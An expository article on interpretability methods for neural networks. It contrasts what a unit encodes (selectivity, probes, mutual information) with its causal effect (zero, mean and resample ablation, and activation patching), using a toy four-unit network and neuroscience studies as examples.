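# Selectivity and causal contribution of units in trained neural networks

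## What it means for a unit to encode a variable and to drive behaviour

An artificial neural network is a program that uses many simple computing elements, called units, to turn an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, and nobody assigns the units their functions. Researchers therefore often study a trained network unit by unit to learn how it works. They may ask what a unit encodes, meaning whether its activity rises and falls with some variable, such as the presence of a dog in a picture or the time since a signal. They may also ask what the unit does, meaning whether changing its activity would change the network's behaviour.

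Evidence that a unit encodes a variable does not establish that the unit drives behaviour. A unit that is active for dogs sometimes makes the network answer "dog", but a unit can track a variable closely and have no effect on the output. A unit can also be essential to the network without tracking any particular variable.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for studying networks, gives a practical reason to distinguish what a unit encodes from what it causes. Suppose a language model refuses a request. The model will probably behave sensibly on new requests if an internal representation of toxicity caused the refusal, but probably not if the mere mention of a demographic group did. Representations of both may well be active when the model refuses, so we can't tell from activity alone which one caused the refusal.

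### Units, weights and the readout

At any moment each unit holds a number, called its activation or activity. Each connection has a numerical weight. The network computes a unit's activation by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adding up the products and applying a fixed function f to the sum. A common f sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The readout is the last set of weights, which combines activations into the output.

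In a feedforward network, such as most image classifiers, activity passes once through a stack of layers. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself at every time step:

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t))

Here h(t) is the list of the units' activations at step t, and x(t) is the input at that step. U holds the weights from the input to the units, and W holds the weights from the units to one another. The readout is y(t) = R h(t), where R holds the weights from the units to the output.

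Because of this feedback, a unit can affect the output through other units as well as directly. If a unit has a weight of 1 onto itself and no other input, and f leaves numbers unchanged, an activation of 0.8 will still be 0.8 a hundred steps later, so the unit works as a memory. Even if its weight in R is zero, the unit may be essential, because other units can receive its activation through W and affect the output through the readout.

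### Neurons, directions and learned features

Researchers usually study single neurons, which are part of the network's architecture and are easy to list and to change one at a time. But a neuron may respond to several things with nothing obvious in common. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. There is no single answer to what such a "polysemantic" neuron encodes.

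The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network with n neurons represents many more than n concepts by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted sum of neuron activations. The directions overlap, but the concepts interfere little with each other because only a few are active on any one input. For two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂, a direction is d = α·a₁ + β·a₂. If the network represents concepts as directions like d, then d is a better unit to study than either neuron.

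The numbers α and β are not part of the network, though, so a researcher has to choose them from infinitely many candidates. The researcher can find a direction by training a classifier for a concept chosen in advance, or by training a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to reconstruct the network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Either way, the researcher has fitted the unit to the network, and Mueller and colleagues warn that the fitting introduces its own confounds.

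In 2026 several researchers returned to studying individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing language models as autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies one open language model and concludes that most of its neurons have either a single computational function or one that has far more causal effect than the others, though some really are polysemantic. Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model that did much to popularise the idea.

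Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. The two questions seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

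Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are the right unit, and the answer may depend on the model. Tigges and colleagues had shown that their model loses little when, at each step, it keeps only its most strongly active neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models and found that, for each token (a word or piece of a word), larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The definitions of encoding and doing apply whether the unit is a neuron, a direction or a learned feature, as long as one can read its activity and change it.

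### Tuning, selectivity and causal contribution

A unit's tuning is how its activity varies with the value of a variable. Plotting the unit's average activity against the variable gives a curve. Selectivity reduces that curve to a number for how strongly the activity distinguishes values of the variable or classes of input. For a variable with two values, one simple version is the difference between the unit's mean activities at those values. Measuring tuning or selectivity only requires running the network and recording its activity, not intervening on it.

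Causal contribution is the change in a stated measure of behaviour when somebody changes the unit's activity. Mueller and colleagues write it as an indirect effect, so named because the influence of the input on the output runs through the unit:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the network's input and m is the measure of behaviour, for instance the probability of the correct answer. In the ordinary run, the unit z takes its natural value z₁. In the altered run, the experimenter forces it to z₂, which might be zero (an ablation) or the value the unit had on a different input (activation patching). The "do" indicates that the value is set rather than observed. Forcing the unit to be silent while keeping the input the same isolates the unit's effect. Comparing inputs on which the unit happens to be silent with other inputs does not, because the two sets of inputs also differ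 in many other respects.

### A network with four units

A toy network makes the definitions concrete. Its input is a variable s that is +1 on half of the trials and −1 on the other half, and its task is to report which. It has four units, A, B, C and D. The output is

y = C(0·A + 2·B + 0·D)

and the network's choice is the sign of y. Since B = 0.5s and C = 1, the output is 1 × 2 × 0.5s = s, and every choice is correct. When y is exactly zero it has no sign, and the network has to guess.

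| Unit | Activity | Route to the output | Gap in mean activity between s = +1 and s = −1 | Correct choices after zeroing the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | weight 0 | 2 | 100% |
| B | 0.5s | weight 2 | 1 | 50% |
| C | always 1 | multiplies the whole sum | 0 | 50% |
| D | random noise | weight 0 | 0 | 100% |

The four units show all four combinations of selectivity and causal effect. A is selective for s but does not affect the choice. B is selective for s and essential to the choice. C carries no information about s, but removing it reduces the choices to chance. D neither encodes s nor affects the choice. Ranking the units by the difference in their activity across values of s would put A first, even though deleting A would not change the choices.

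A also shows why "do" matters. A correlates perfectly with the network's choice, which is +1 whenever A is +1. But forcing A to +1 on a trial where s is −1 leaves the choice at −1.

Some calculus shows where the two rankings come apart. Treat s for a moment as if it could vary smoothly. The influence of s on the output through a unit with activity h is a product:

(∂y/∂h) · (dh/ds)

The factor dh/ds describes the path from the input to the unit, which selectivity roughly measures. The factor ∂y/∂h describes the path from the unit to the output. For A, the product ∂y/∂h × dh/ds is 0 × 1 = 0. For B it is 2C × 0.5, which equals 1 when C is 1, so the whole influence of s on y passes through B. For C it is 2B × 0 = 0, because C never varies. But ∂y/∂h for B is 2C, so setting C to zero removes B's influence on y. A unit can therefore matter by controlling how strongly other units affect the output,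 and no analysis of what C encodes about s would reveal that.

### The path in and the path out

Selectivity is evidence about how the input affects a unit. It bears on the unit's causal contribution only to the extent that something downstream uses the unit's output. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network to work out the curvature of surfaces from shaded images. Its units came to respond much like neurons in the visual cortex that most researchers took for detectors of edges or bars, even though the network was trained to find curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function is hard to deduce from its receptive field (the stimuli that drive it) alone, and that one must also examine its "projective field", the connections it makes to later stages.

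In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that researchers still too often assumed, without testing, that a single neuron's properties mattered to the network's behaviour. Striking pictures of the input that most activates a neuron make this assumption easy to accept.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a pair much like units A and B in one of the company's language models. The pair are learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Both are active on text about the colour green, and both favour green-related words in the output. They are also both active when the model reads a question about the colour of grass, but suppressing one changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

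The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five such look-alikes, each containing one effective feature, and asked another model to identify the effective one. They scored its place in the model's ranking from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last), so guessing would average 0.5. When the model saw only the texts that most activate each feature, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding a list of the later features that each candidate connects to improved the score to 0.381. This is a modest gain on a small, preliminary test, but it is consistent with the missing information being on the output side.

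### Causal for what, by what change, on which inputs

The "green" feature that was idle in the question about grass does affect the model's answer to another question. It connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the strings such as 00FF00 that programmers use for colours. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed the feature, the answer changed to the code for blue. So although suppressing the feature did not change the answer about grass, it would have been wrong to conclude that the feature has no causal role.

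A complete causal claim therefore has to specify a behaviour, an intervention and a set of inputs, and the toy network shows that changing any of them can change the verdict:

- Halve C, and y shrinks from ±1 to ±0.5. The choices stay the same, so C looks irrelevant if the measure is the choice and important if the measure is the size of y.
- Replace C with its average value instead of zero, and nothing happens at all, because C always equals its average. Set it to −1, and every choice is wrong.
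- Test only on trials where s is +1 and replace B with its average over those trials, which is 0.5. B now appears to do nothing, although it carries the entire signal.

### A precedent in neuroscience

Activity in a brain area can predict an animal's choices in a task even when silencing that area has no detectable effect on how well the animal performs it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained monkeys to judge the direction of a moving pattern and report it by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT) and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and computed each neuron's choice probability. This measures how well a neuron's activity predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus is identical, with 0.5 meaning not at all. The mean was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54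 in MT. LIP activity also ramped up during a trial, as a running tally of the evidence would. Silencing MT with a drug cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% over six sessions. Silencing LIP the same way cut it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, a change they could not distinguish from zero. The drug did work in LIP, since it pushed the monkeys' choices away from the affected side in a separate task where they could look at either target freely. Katz and colleagues did not conclude that LIP is useless, because other areas working in parallel might make it unnecessary for this particular task.

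Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced about one and a half times as much of the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) as Katz and colleagues had, and tracked the effect trial by trial. All four monkeys at first made fewer choices towards the affected side. This bias faded over a few hundred trials, although the neurons stayed silent. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys given the same drug as in the earlier study. Katz and colleagues had looked for such compensation and seen none; Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons. A test that began at trial 500 would have suggested that LIP contributed almost nothing to the same decisions it had influenced about an hour earlier.

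## Ranking units by what they encode

Ranking units by what they encode requires a single score for each unit. Researchers compute this score in many ways, which can rank the same units very differently. In the table, h is a unit's activity and v is the variable of interest, such as the class of an image or the time since a signal. The other symbols are defined in the text.

| Ranking | Score of a unit | Computed from |
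|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | (μmax − μother) / (μmax + μother) | activity |
| Correlation | cov(h, v) / (σh σv) | activity |
| Mutual information | H(v) − H(v given h) | activity |
| Difference of class means | (mean of h in class A − mean of h in class B) / σ | activity |
| Probe weight | size of θ, the unit's weight in a classifier | activity |
| Principal-component loading | size of p, the unit's entry in a component | activity |
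| Input weight | w_in · e | the network's weights |
| Logit lens | u · w_out | the network's weights |

Probe weights and principal-component loadings are also weights, but they belong to a separate model that the researcher has fitted to the network's recorded activity.

### Scores for one unit at a time

*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience. The index is (μmax − μother)/(μmax + μother), where μmax is the unit's mean activity for the class that excites it most and μother is its mean activity over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. If activity is never negative, the index ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The index is undefined for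 unit A in the toy network, because its means of 1 and −1 make the denominator zero.

Because the index is a ratio, it does not depend on how strong the response is. A unit that averages 0.001 for dogs and 0 for everything else scores 1, the maximum. The index also compares one class with all the rest, so it undervalues a unit that responds to several. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for just one of them scores 1. A unit that is always 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five scores only (1 − 0.44)/(1 + 0.44) ≈ 0.38, although it halves the number of possible classes on every image.

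Mutual information reverses that order. It measures how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about v, where uncertainty is the entropy H, usually in bits. The five-class unit provides 1 bit about the class and the one-class unit about 0.47 bits, because the one-class unit usually rules out only one class. The two measures also disagree in real networks. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training, and found that the networks with it had substantially lower class selectivity but higher mutual information.

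For a continuous variable, the simplest score is the correlation coefficient, which is the covariance of h and v divided by the product of their standard deviations. It detects activity that rises or falls steadily with v, but it can miss a unit that is most active at middle values. If v is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the unit is active only at 0, the correlation is zero even though the mutual information between h and v is 0.92 bits.

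One drawback of mutual information is that it has to be estimated. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, estimate it with a probe, a model trained to predict v from activity. The probe's average prediction error (its cross-entropy) is never below H(v given h), so subtracting it from H(v) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

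More basically, mutual information does not account for how hard the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues prove that a language model's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, assuming that no two sentences get the same representation. Applied to a whole layer, the measure may therefore reveal a lot about the input but little about what the network has done with it.

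The difference of class means is easier to compute, but it depends on the scale of each unit. A difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) therefore divides the difference by σ, the neuron's spread on ordinary input. To find neurons for Python's "for" loop in a code-writing model, Wilam compared generated programs containing such loops with programs that used the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment. A score of 2 means that the neuron's mean activation is 2σ higher on the programs with loops than on the others. The score still misses units whose variability differs between classes but whose mean does not.

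The ranking also depends on how positions in a program are grouped and on the mix of programs used. Wilam measured σ separately for different kinds of position. With coarser groupings, the top 5% of neurons overlapped with the original top 5% by a median of 0.73 to 0.87. Changing the mix of programs changed the scores more than twice as much as drawing a fresh sample from the same mix.

The neurons at the top of Wilam's ranking matter to the model's predictions, at least collectively. For 14 of the 16 concepts tested, zeroing the concept's top 5% of neurons at the end of pretraining raised the model's prediction error more than zeroing random sets of the same size did. But each set contained 7,373 neurons, so we can't infer that any particular neuron near the top has an effect.

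### Probe weights

A probe can use all the units at once. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained linear probes to predict properties of words, such as their part of speech, from the activity of translation and language models. For each label, such as "verb", a linear probe multiplies every unit's activity by a weight θ, adds up the products and converts the totals into probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues then ranked neurons by the absolute value of θ. They trained the probe to minimise

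loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The λ₁ penalty pushes many weights to zero. On its own, it tends to keep one neuron from a group of similar ones and drop the rest. The λ₂ penalty counteracts this by spreading weight over the group. To combine the rankings for several labels, the researchers first took the neurons that make up a small share of each label's total weight, then raised the share step by step and added new neurons to the list as they appeared.

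The two λ settings therefore affect which units rank highest. The scale of a unit's activity also affects its rank, because a unit with ten times the activity needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the probe.

How much the ranking matters depends on the property. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues trained probes on the language model BERT and then zeroed most of a probe's inputs (*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020). When the probe kept only the top-ranked fifth of neurons, it identified parts of speech with 90% accuracy, against 28% for a random fifth. On a harder task, labelling each word's grammatical role, the figures were 75% and 71%. The random fifth did nearly as well on this task because the information was spread over many neurons.

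### A large weight without any signal

A probe can also give a large weight to a unit that carries no information about the variable, if that unit helps cancel noise in another unit. Suppose a signal s is +1 or −1 and noise n is +3 or −3, with all four combinations equally likely. Unit 1 has activity s + n and unit 2 has activity n.

| s | n | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
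| +1 | +3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| −1 | +3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The weights (1, −1) recover s perfectly, so a ranking by absolute weight places the two units equally. But unit 2 is unrelated to s, and its mean activity is zero for both values of s. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used a version of this example without specific numbers in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) to warn neuroscientists against using a classifier's weights to infer where the brain carries a signal. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives a signal-free channel twice the weight of the informative one. Adding the signal-free channel raises the correlation with the true class from 0.83 to 0.92.

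Their remedy is to convert the weights w into an "activation pattern" a, which gives the strength of the signal in each unit:

a = Σₓ w / var(ŝ)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the units' activity and ŝ is the probe's output. In the example, unit 1 has variance 10, unit 2 has variance 9, their covariance is 9, and ŝ has variance 1. So

a₁ = 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 9 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 0

The pattern correctly assigns the whole signal to unit 1. With a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each unit and that output, so it again scores units one at a time. Haufe and colleagues note that the weights reliably show which units carry the signal only when the units are uncorrelated with one another. Otherwise the opposite mistake is also possible, because a unit that carries the signal may get a small weight.

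Unit 2 may still be essential to the network, even though it encodes nothing about s. Suppose that the network bases its choice on unit 1 minus unit 2. If we set unit 2 to zero, the difference becomes 4, −2, 2 and −4, and its sign matches s only half of the time. The probe's weight on unit 2 would have been a clue, but only because we assumed that the network combines the units in the same way as the probe, which we usually don't know. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) similarly warn that decoding models can't in general serve as models of how the brain processes information.

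### Rankings by embedding weight

Principal component analysis summarises the activity of a population with a few numbers. The first component is the direction in which the population's activity varies most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. At time t the list of activities is

h(t) = mean + c₁(t) p₁ + c₂(t) p₂ + …

where each p is a fixed list with one entry per unit, the unit's loading, and each c says how far the population has moved along that component. If c₁ rises steadily with elapsed time, it's tempting to rank units by the size of their loadings on p₁ and treat the top ones as the network's clock.

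But loadings largely follow variance. Unless all units are first put on the same scale, a unit that varies by 10 will usually have a larger loading than one that varies by 0.1, even if the smaller variation determines the answer. A unit's variance equals the sum, over all components, of its squared loading times the component's variance. The loadings are also calculated without the variable v or the output, so the readout may not use the largest component and may depend on a small one.

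Units can be ranked by their input weights, which are part of the network itself. In a recurrent network, these are the entries of the matrix U. In a language model, the equivalent is w_in · e, which measures how well the unit's incoming weights match the embedding e, the list of numbers that represents a given token at the model's input. This score reflects only the input's direct effect on the unit. A unit with no direct input weight can still follow the input closely through other units, and signals from other units can cancel a strong direct input.

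The logit lens can be used to measure a unit's direct effect on the model's output. Many language models carry a running list of numbers from layer to layer, and each unit adds its activity times its outgoing weights, w_out, to that list. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the list and that token's output weights, u. If we ignore the layers in between and a final rescaling step, increasing a unit's activity by 1 raises the token's score by u · w_out. Ranking units by this number for "green" identifies those that most directly promote the word.

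The logit lens comes closer to measuring an effect than the other scores, but it leaves out how often the unit is active and what later layers do with its output. For example, Anthropic's two "green" features both promote green-related words, but only one affected the answer about grass. In language models, the tokens that a unit promotes may also differ from those that activate it.

Ranking units by their weights can give a different order from ranking them by their activity. To shrink image classifiers by removing parts, people often rank the units, called filters, by the sum of their absolute weights, which predicts fairly well how much removing a filter damages the network. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between this sum and class selectivity in a network trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, and a negative correlation in a smaller network.

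None of these scores measures a unit's total effect on the network's output. In terms of the earlier product (∂y/∂h) · (dh/ds), tuning scores roughly estimate dh/ds, and input weights give the direct part of it. The logit lens gives the direct part of ∂y/∂h. Probe weights and loadings describe models that the researcher added. Measuring all of ∂y/∂h requires following every path from the unit to the output, or changing the unit and observing how the output changes.

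### What a score needs for comparison

A researcher has to check that a unit encodes something before asking whether the encoding matters. Large networks have so many units that some will look selective by chance. The model in Wilam's study has 147,456 neurons, so a test with a false-positive rate of 5% would label about 7,400 of them selective even if the labels were meaningless.

One check is to shuffle the labels and recompute the scores. Wilam did this for 31 concepts. The overall size of the real response was at least 7 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled responses for every concept, and typically about 11 times.

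A shuffled-label control has to preserve any shortcut the researcher wants to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

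Probes need a further check because they can memorise labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This is a property of the probe and is distinct from the selectivity of a unit.

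A linear probe on the language model ELMo identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the control task with 71.2%, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, since it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units widened the gap to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on parts of speech.

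The control can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had the larger gap over the control, 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer may have done better only because it makes words easier to recognise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats a large gap as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind this. They argue that if the goal is to measure information, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the information in the representation, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available. Their baseline is the information in the word alone, without context. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than such a baseline in only five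 of eleven languages.

The dispute is partly about what "encode" should mean. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe can underestimate the information present. But information that only a powerful probe can extract is less interesting to someone who wants to know what the rest of the network could easily use, and a control task helps identify such information.

Control tasks can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts a language model to perform the task instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang assume that the representation can't help with random labels, which may be false.

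An untrained network with random weights is a different kind of baseline, which shows how much selectivity comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. In Wilam's study, probes on the neurons of an untrained model distinguished a concept from its control with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Untrained recurrent networks can also contain "time cells", units that are active at a particular moment.

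### Spatial cells in networks that recognise objects

The hippocampal formation, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains cells with simple tuning. Place cells are active when an animal is in a particular location, head-direction cells when it faces a particular way, and border cells when it is near a wall. Many neuroscientists think these cells underlie an internal map of space. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) asked whether such tuning could arise in a system unrelated to navigation.

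The researchers built a virtual laboratory and moved a camera around a square area within it. The camera took 24 views at each of 289 locations, turning 15 degrees between views. They fed the pictures to several object-recognition networks: the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. They tested each network after training on photographs and with random weights. None was trained to navigate.

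Luo and colleagues then applied criteria from earlier research on spatial cells. For place cells, they counted the patches of the area in which a unit was active, including only those within a certain size range, and noted the unit's peak activity. For head direction, they represented the unit's average activity in each of the 24 directions as an arrow and averaged the arrows. A long average arrow meant a strong preference for one direction. For border cells, they compared activity near each wall with activity in the centre.

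Many units in the networks passed. Most had mixed tuning, often for both place and direction, but some resembled the textbook cell types. Linear regressions trained on a layer's activity at 30% of the locations predicted location, heading and distance to the nearest wall at new locations far better than guessing, in both trained and untrained networks.

To find out whether the spatial units were responsible, Luo and colleagues ranked units by each spatial criterion, removed the top ones from the regression's inputs and retrained it on the rest. Removing even a large share hardly worsened the predictions, and removing random units had much the same effect. Removing the units with the largest regression weights did more damage, although some spatial information remained. They concluded that spatial cell types may be an inevitable by-product of complex networks and superfluous to spatial cognition.

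The journal eLife called the findings important but the evidence for the conclusion incomplete. The three reviewers whose reports it published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* raised several objections:

- The virtual room may be unusually easy. Its walls have distinctive features, so simple visual filters might be enough to identify a location.
- Spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark, which a purely visual model can't explain. The study also leaves out grid cells, which are active at regularly spaced locations.
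- The units' tuning may be a poor match for real cells. Head-direction cells in the brain depend only weakly on location, whereas the example units depended on it strongly. Place units that were indifferent to direction were a small minority.
- The case for spatial cells in the brain also rests on experiments that manipulate them, which the authors do not address.

One reviewer also complained that training with a spatial error signal turned the networks into navigation systems. But the study trained only the regression this way and kept the networks' weights fixed. Luo and colleagues replied more generally that they meant the networks as a null hypothesis to rule out before claiming a special role for a cell type, not as a model of the brain. They planned further tests with blurred images and different rooms.

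The result is persuasive as a null hypothesis. If a network with random weights contains units that meet the usual criteria for place cells, meeting those criteria is not enough to show that a unit is for navigation. But the hypothesis has to be compared with data, and one reviewer pointed out that Luo and colleagues never tested whether real spatial cells are more numerous or more reliable than those in their networks.

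The claim that the units are superfluous is much weaker, because excluding units from a decoder does not test their effect on behaviour. The excluded units stayed active and continued to feed the network's later layers, while the regression could learn new weights for the remaining units. The experiment shows that other units carry enough of the same information for a retrained regression to use, but a network's own downstream connections might not be able to switch to them. These networks also had no spatial behaviour to disrupt. The same reviewer suggested the missing experiment, which is to disable the tuned units in a network that performs a navigation task and see whether it can still navigate.

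## Changing a unit's activity and measuring the effect

Researchers can disable or alter a unit in several ways, which can give different results. Each way measures or estimates the indirect effect defined earlier, m(x) − m(x | do(unit = v)). They differ mainly in v, the value that replaces the unit's natural activity a. In the table, a′ is the unit's activity on a second input x′, and k is a number the researcher picks.

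| Intervention | New value v | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the network need the unit's output at all? |
| Mean ablation | the unit's average over many inputs | Does it matter that the unit's activity varies? |
| Resample ablation | a′, with x′ drawn at random | Does it matter that the activity belongs to this input? |
| Activation patching | a′, with x′ chosen as a partner for x | Does the unit carry the difference between x and x′? |
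| Graded scaling | a + k(a′ − a), or k·a | How does the effect grow with the size of the change? |
| Gradient estimate | none, only a calculation | Roughly what would patching do? |

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation is suitable for shrinking a network because it shows the effect of removing a unit. It is also reasonable for units that are often at zero. But suppose a unit's activity always lies between 5 and 6. Setting it to zero removes the variation, which is at most 1, and also a constant of about 5.5 that the next layer adapted to during training. Most of the damage may come from losing the constant, which carries no information about the input.

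Mean ablation keeps a unit's mean activation and removes only the variation around it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this slightly more principled than zeroing, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. However, a unit may never take its mean value. For example, unit B in the toy network is always 0.5 or −0.5, but its mean is 0.

Resample ablation replaces a unit's activity with its activity on another input, so the value is always one the unit actually takes. The result depends on which input the researcher draws, so the researcher has to average it over many draws. Resample ablation is the better choice when a unit's activity falls into separate clusters.

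### Activation patching between paired inputs

To complete "The Colosseum is in", a language model has to register that the sentence is in English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a unit will do damage if the unit matters for any of these, so the damage doesn't identify which one is involved. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend patching in most situations, because the researcher can choose a second input that differs from the first in only one respect. Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" tests whether the unit matters for identifying the landmark, while patching in activity from an Italian version of the sentence tests whether it matters for identifying the language.

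Patching does not find the units responsible for what the two inputs share. For example, if both prompts ask for the country that a politician leads, patching will not find the units that make the answer a country.

Patching can go in either direction. Researchers call the input on which the network shows the behaviour "clean" and its partner "corrupted". Copying corrupted activity into the clean run, known as noising, tests whether the unit's normal activity is necessary for the behaviour. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run, known as denoising, tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends dividing the result by the gap between the two runs. For denoising this gives

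score = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

Noising and denoising the same unit can have different effects. Suppose that units P and Q are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the output is 1 only when both units are 1, noising P changes the output to 0, but denoising P doesn't restore it to 1, because Q is still 0. If the output is 1 when either unit is 1, noising P has no effect, but denoising P restores the output to 1.

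Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two always differ by an interaction term:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction measures how much the unit's effect depends on activity in the rest of the network. It is 1 in the "both" case and −1 in the "either" case. It shrinks when the two inputs produce similar activity, and it is zero if everything after the unit is linear.

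The direction of patching can greatly change how units rank. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words, by patching in each direction. When the paired sentences differed only in one singular or plural word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in the small version of GPT-2. In another task, the model completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John, then says that John gave something to someone, but stops before the recipient's name. The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. When the other sentence in each pair had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.51 in the same model and 0.15 in the next larger version. Researchers who rank units by patching should therefore report the direction and preferably run both.

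### Three interventions on the four-unit network

In the toy network, B = 0.5s, C = 1 and the output is y = 2BC. The table gives the share of correct choices after each intervention.

| Unit | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Patched from the opposite input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| D | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Patching B from a trial with the opposite value of s turns 0.5s into −0.5s, so the output becomes −s and every choice is wrong. Zeroing B only leaves the choices at chance. Patching therefore gives stronger evidence that B carries the signal, because it makes the network produce the answer to the other input.

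The measured effect of C depends on the intervention. As before, setting C to zero destroys the choice, while replacing it with its mean changes nothing. Patching in its value from the opposite input also changes nothing, because C is 1 on both inputs. So C matters in the sense that the network cannot make the choice without it, but it does not carry information about the value of s.

### Graded scaling

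An ablation tests only one value of a unit's activity. A researcher can instead set the activity to v = a + k(a′ − a) and record m as k increases in steps from 0 (the unit's activity on the original input) to 1 (its activity on the partner input).

Scaling a unit's activity by a range of factors shows whether its effect builds up steadily or appears at a threshold. If we multiply C by k, the output y changes in proportion to k, but the choices are all correct for any positive k, at chance for k = 0 (zero ablation) and all wrong for any negative k.

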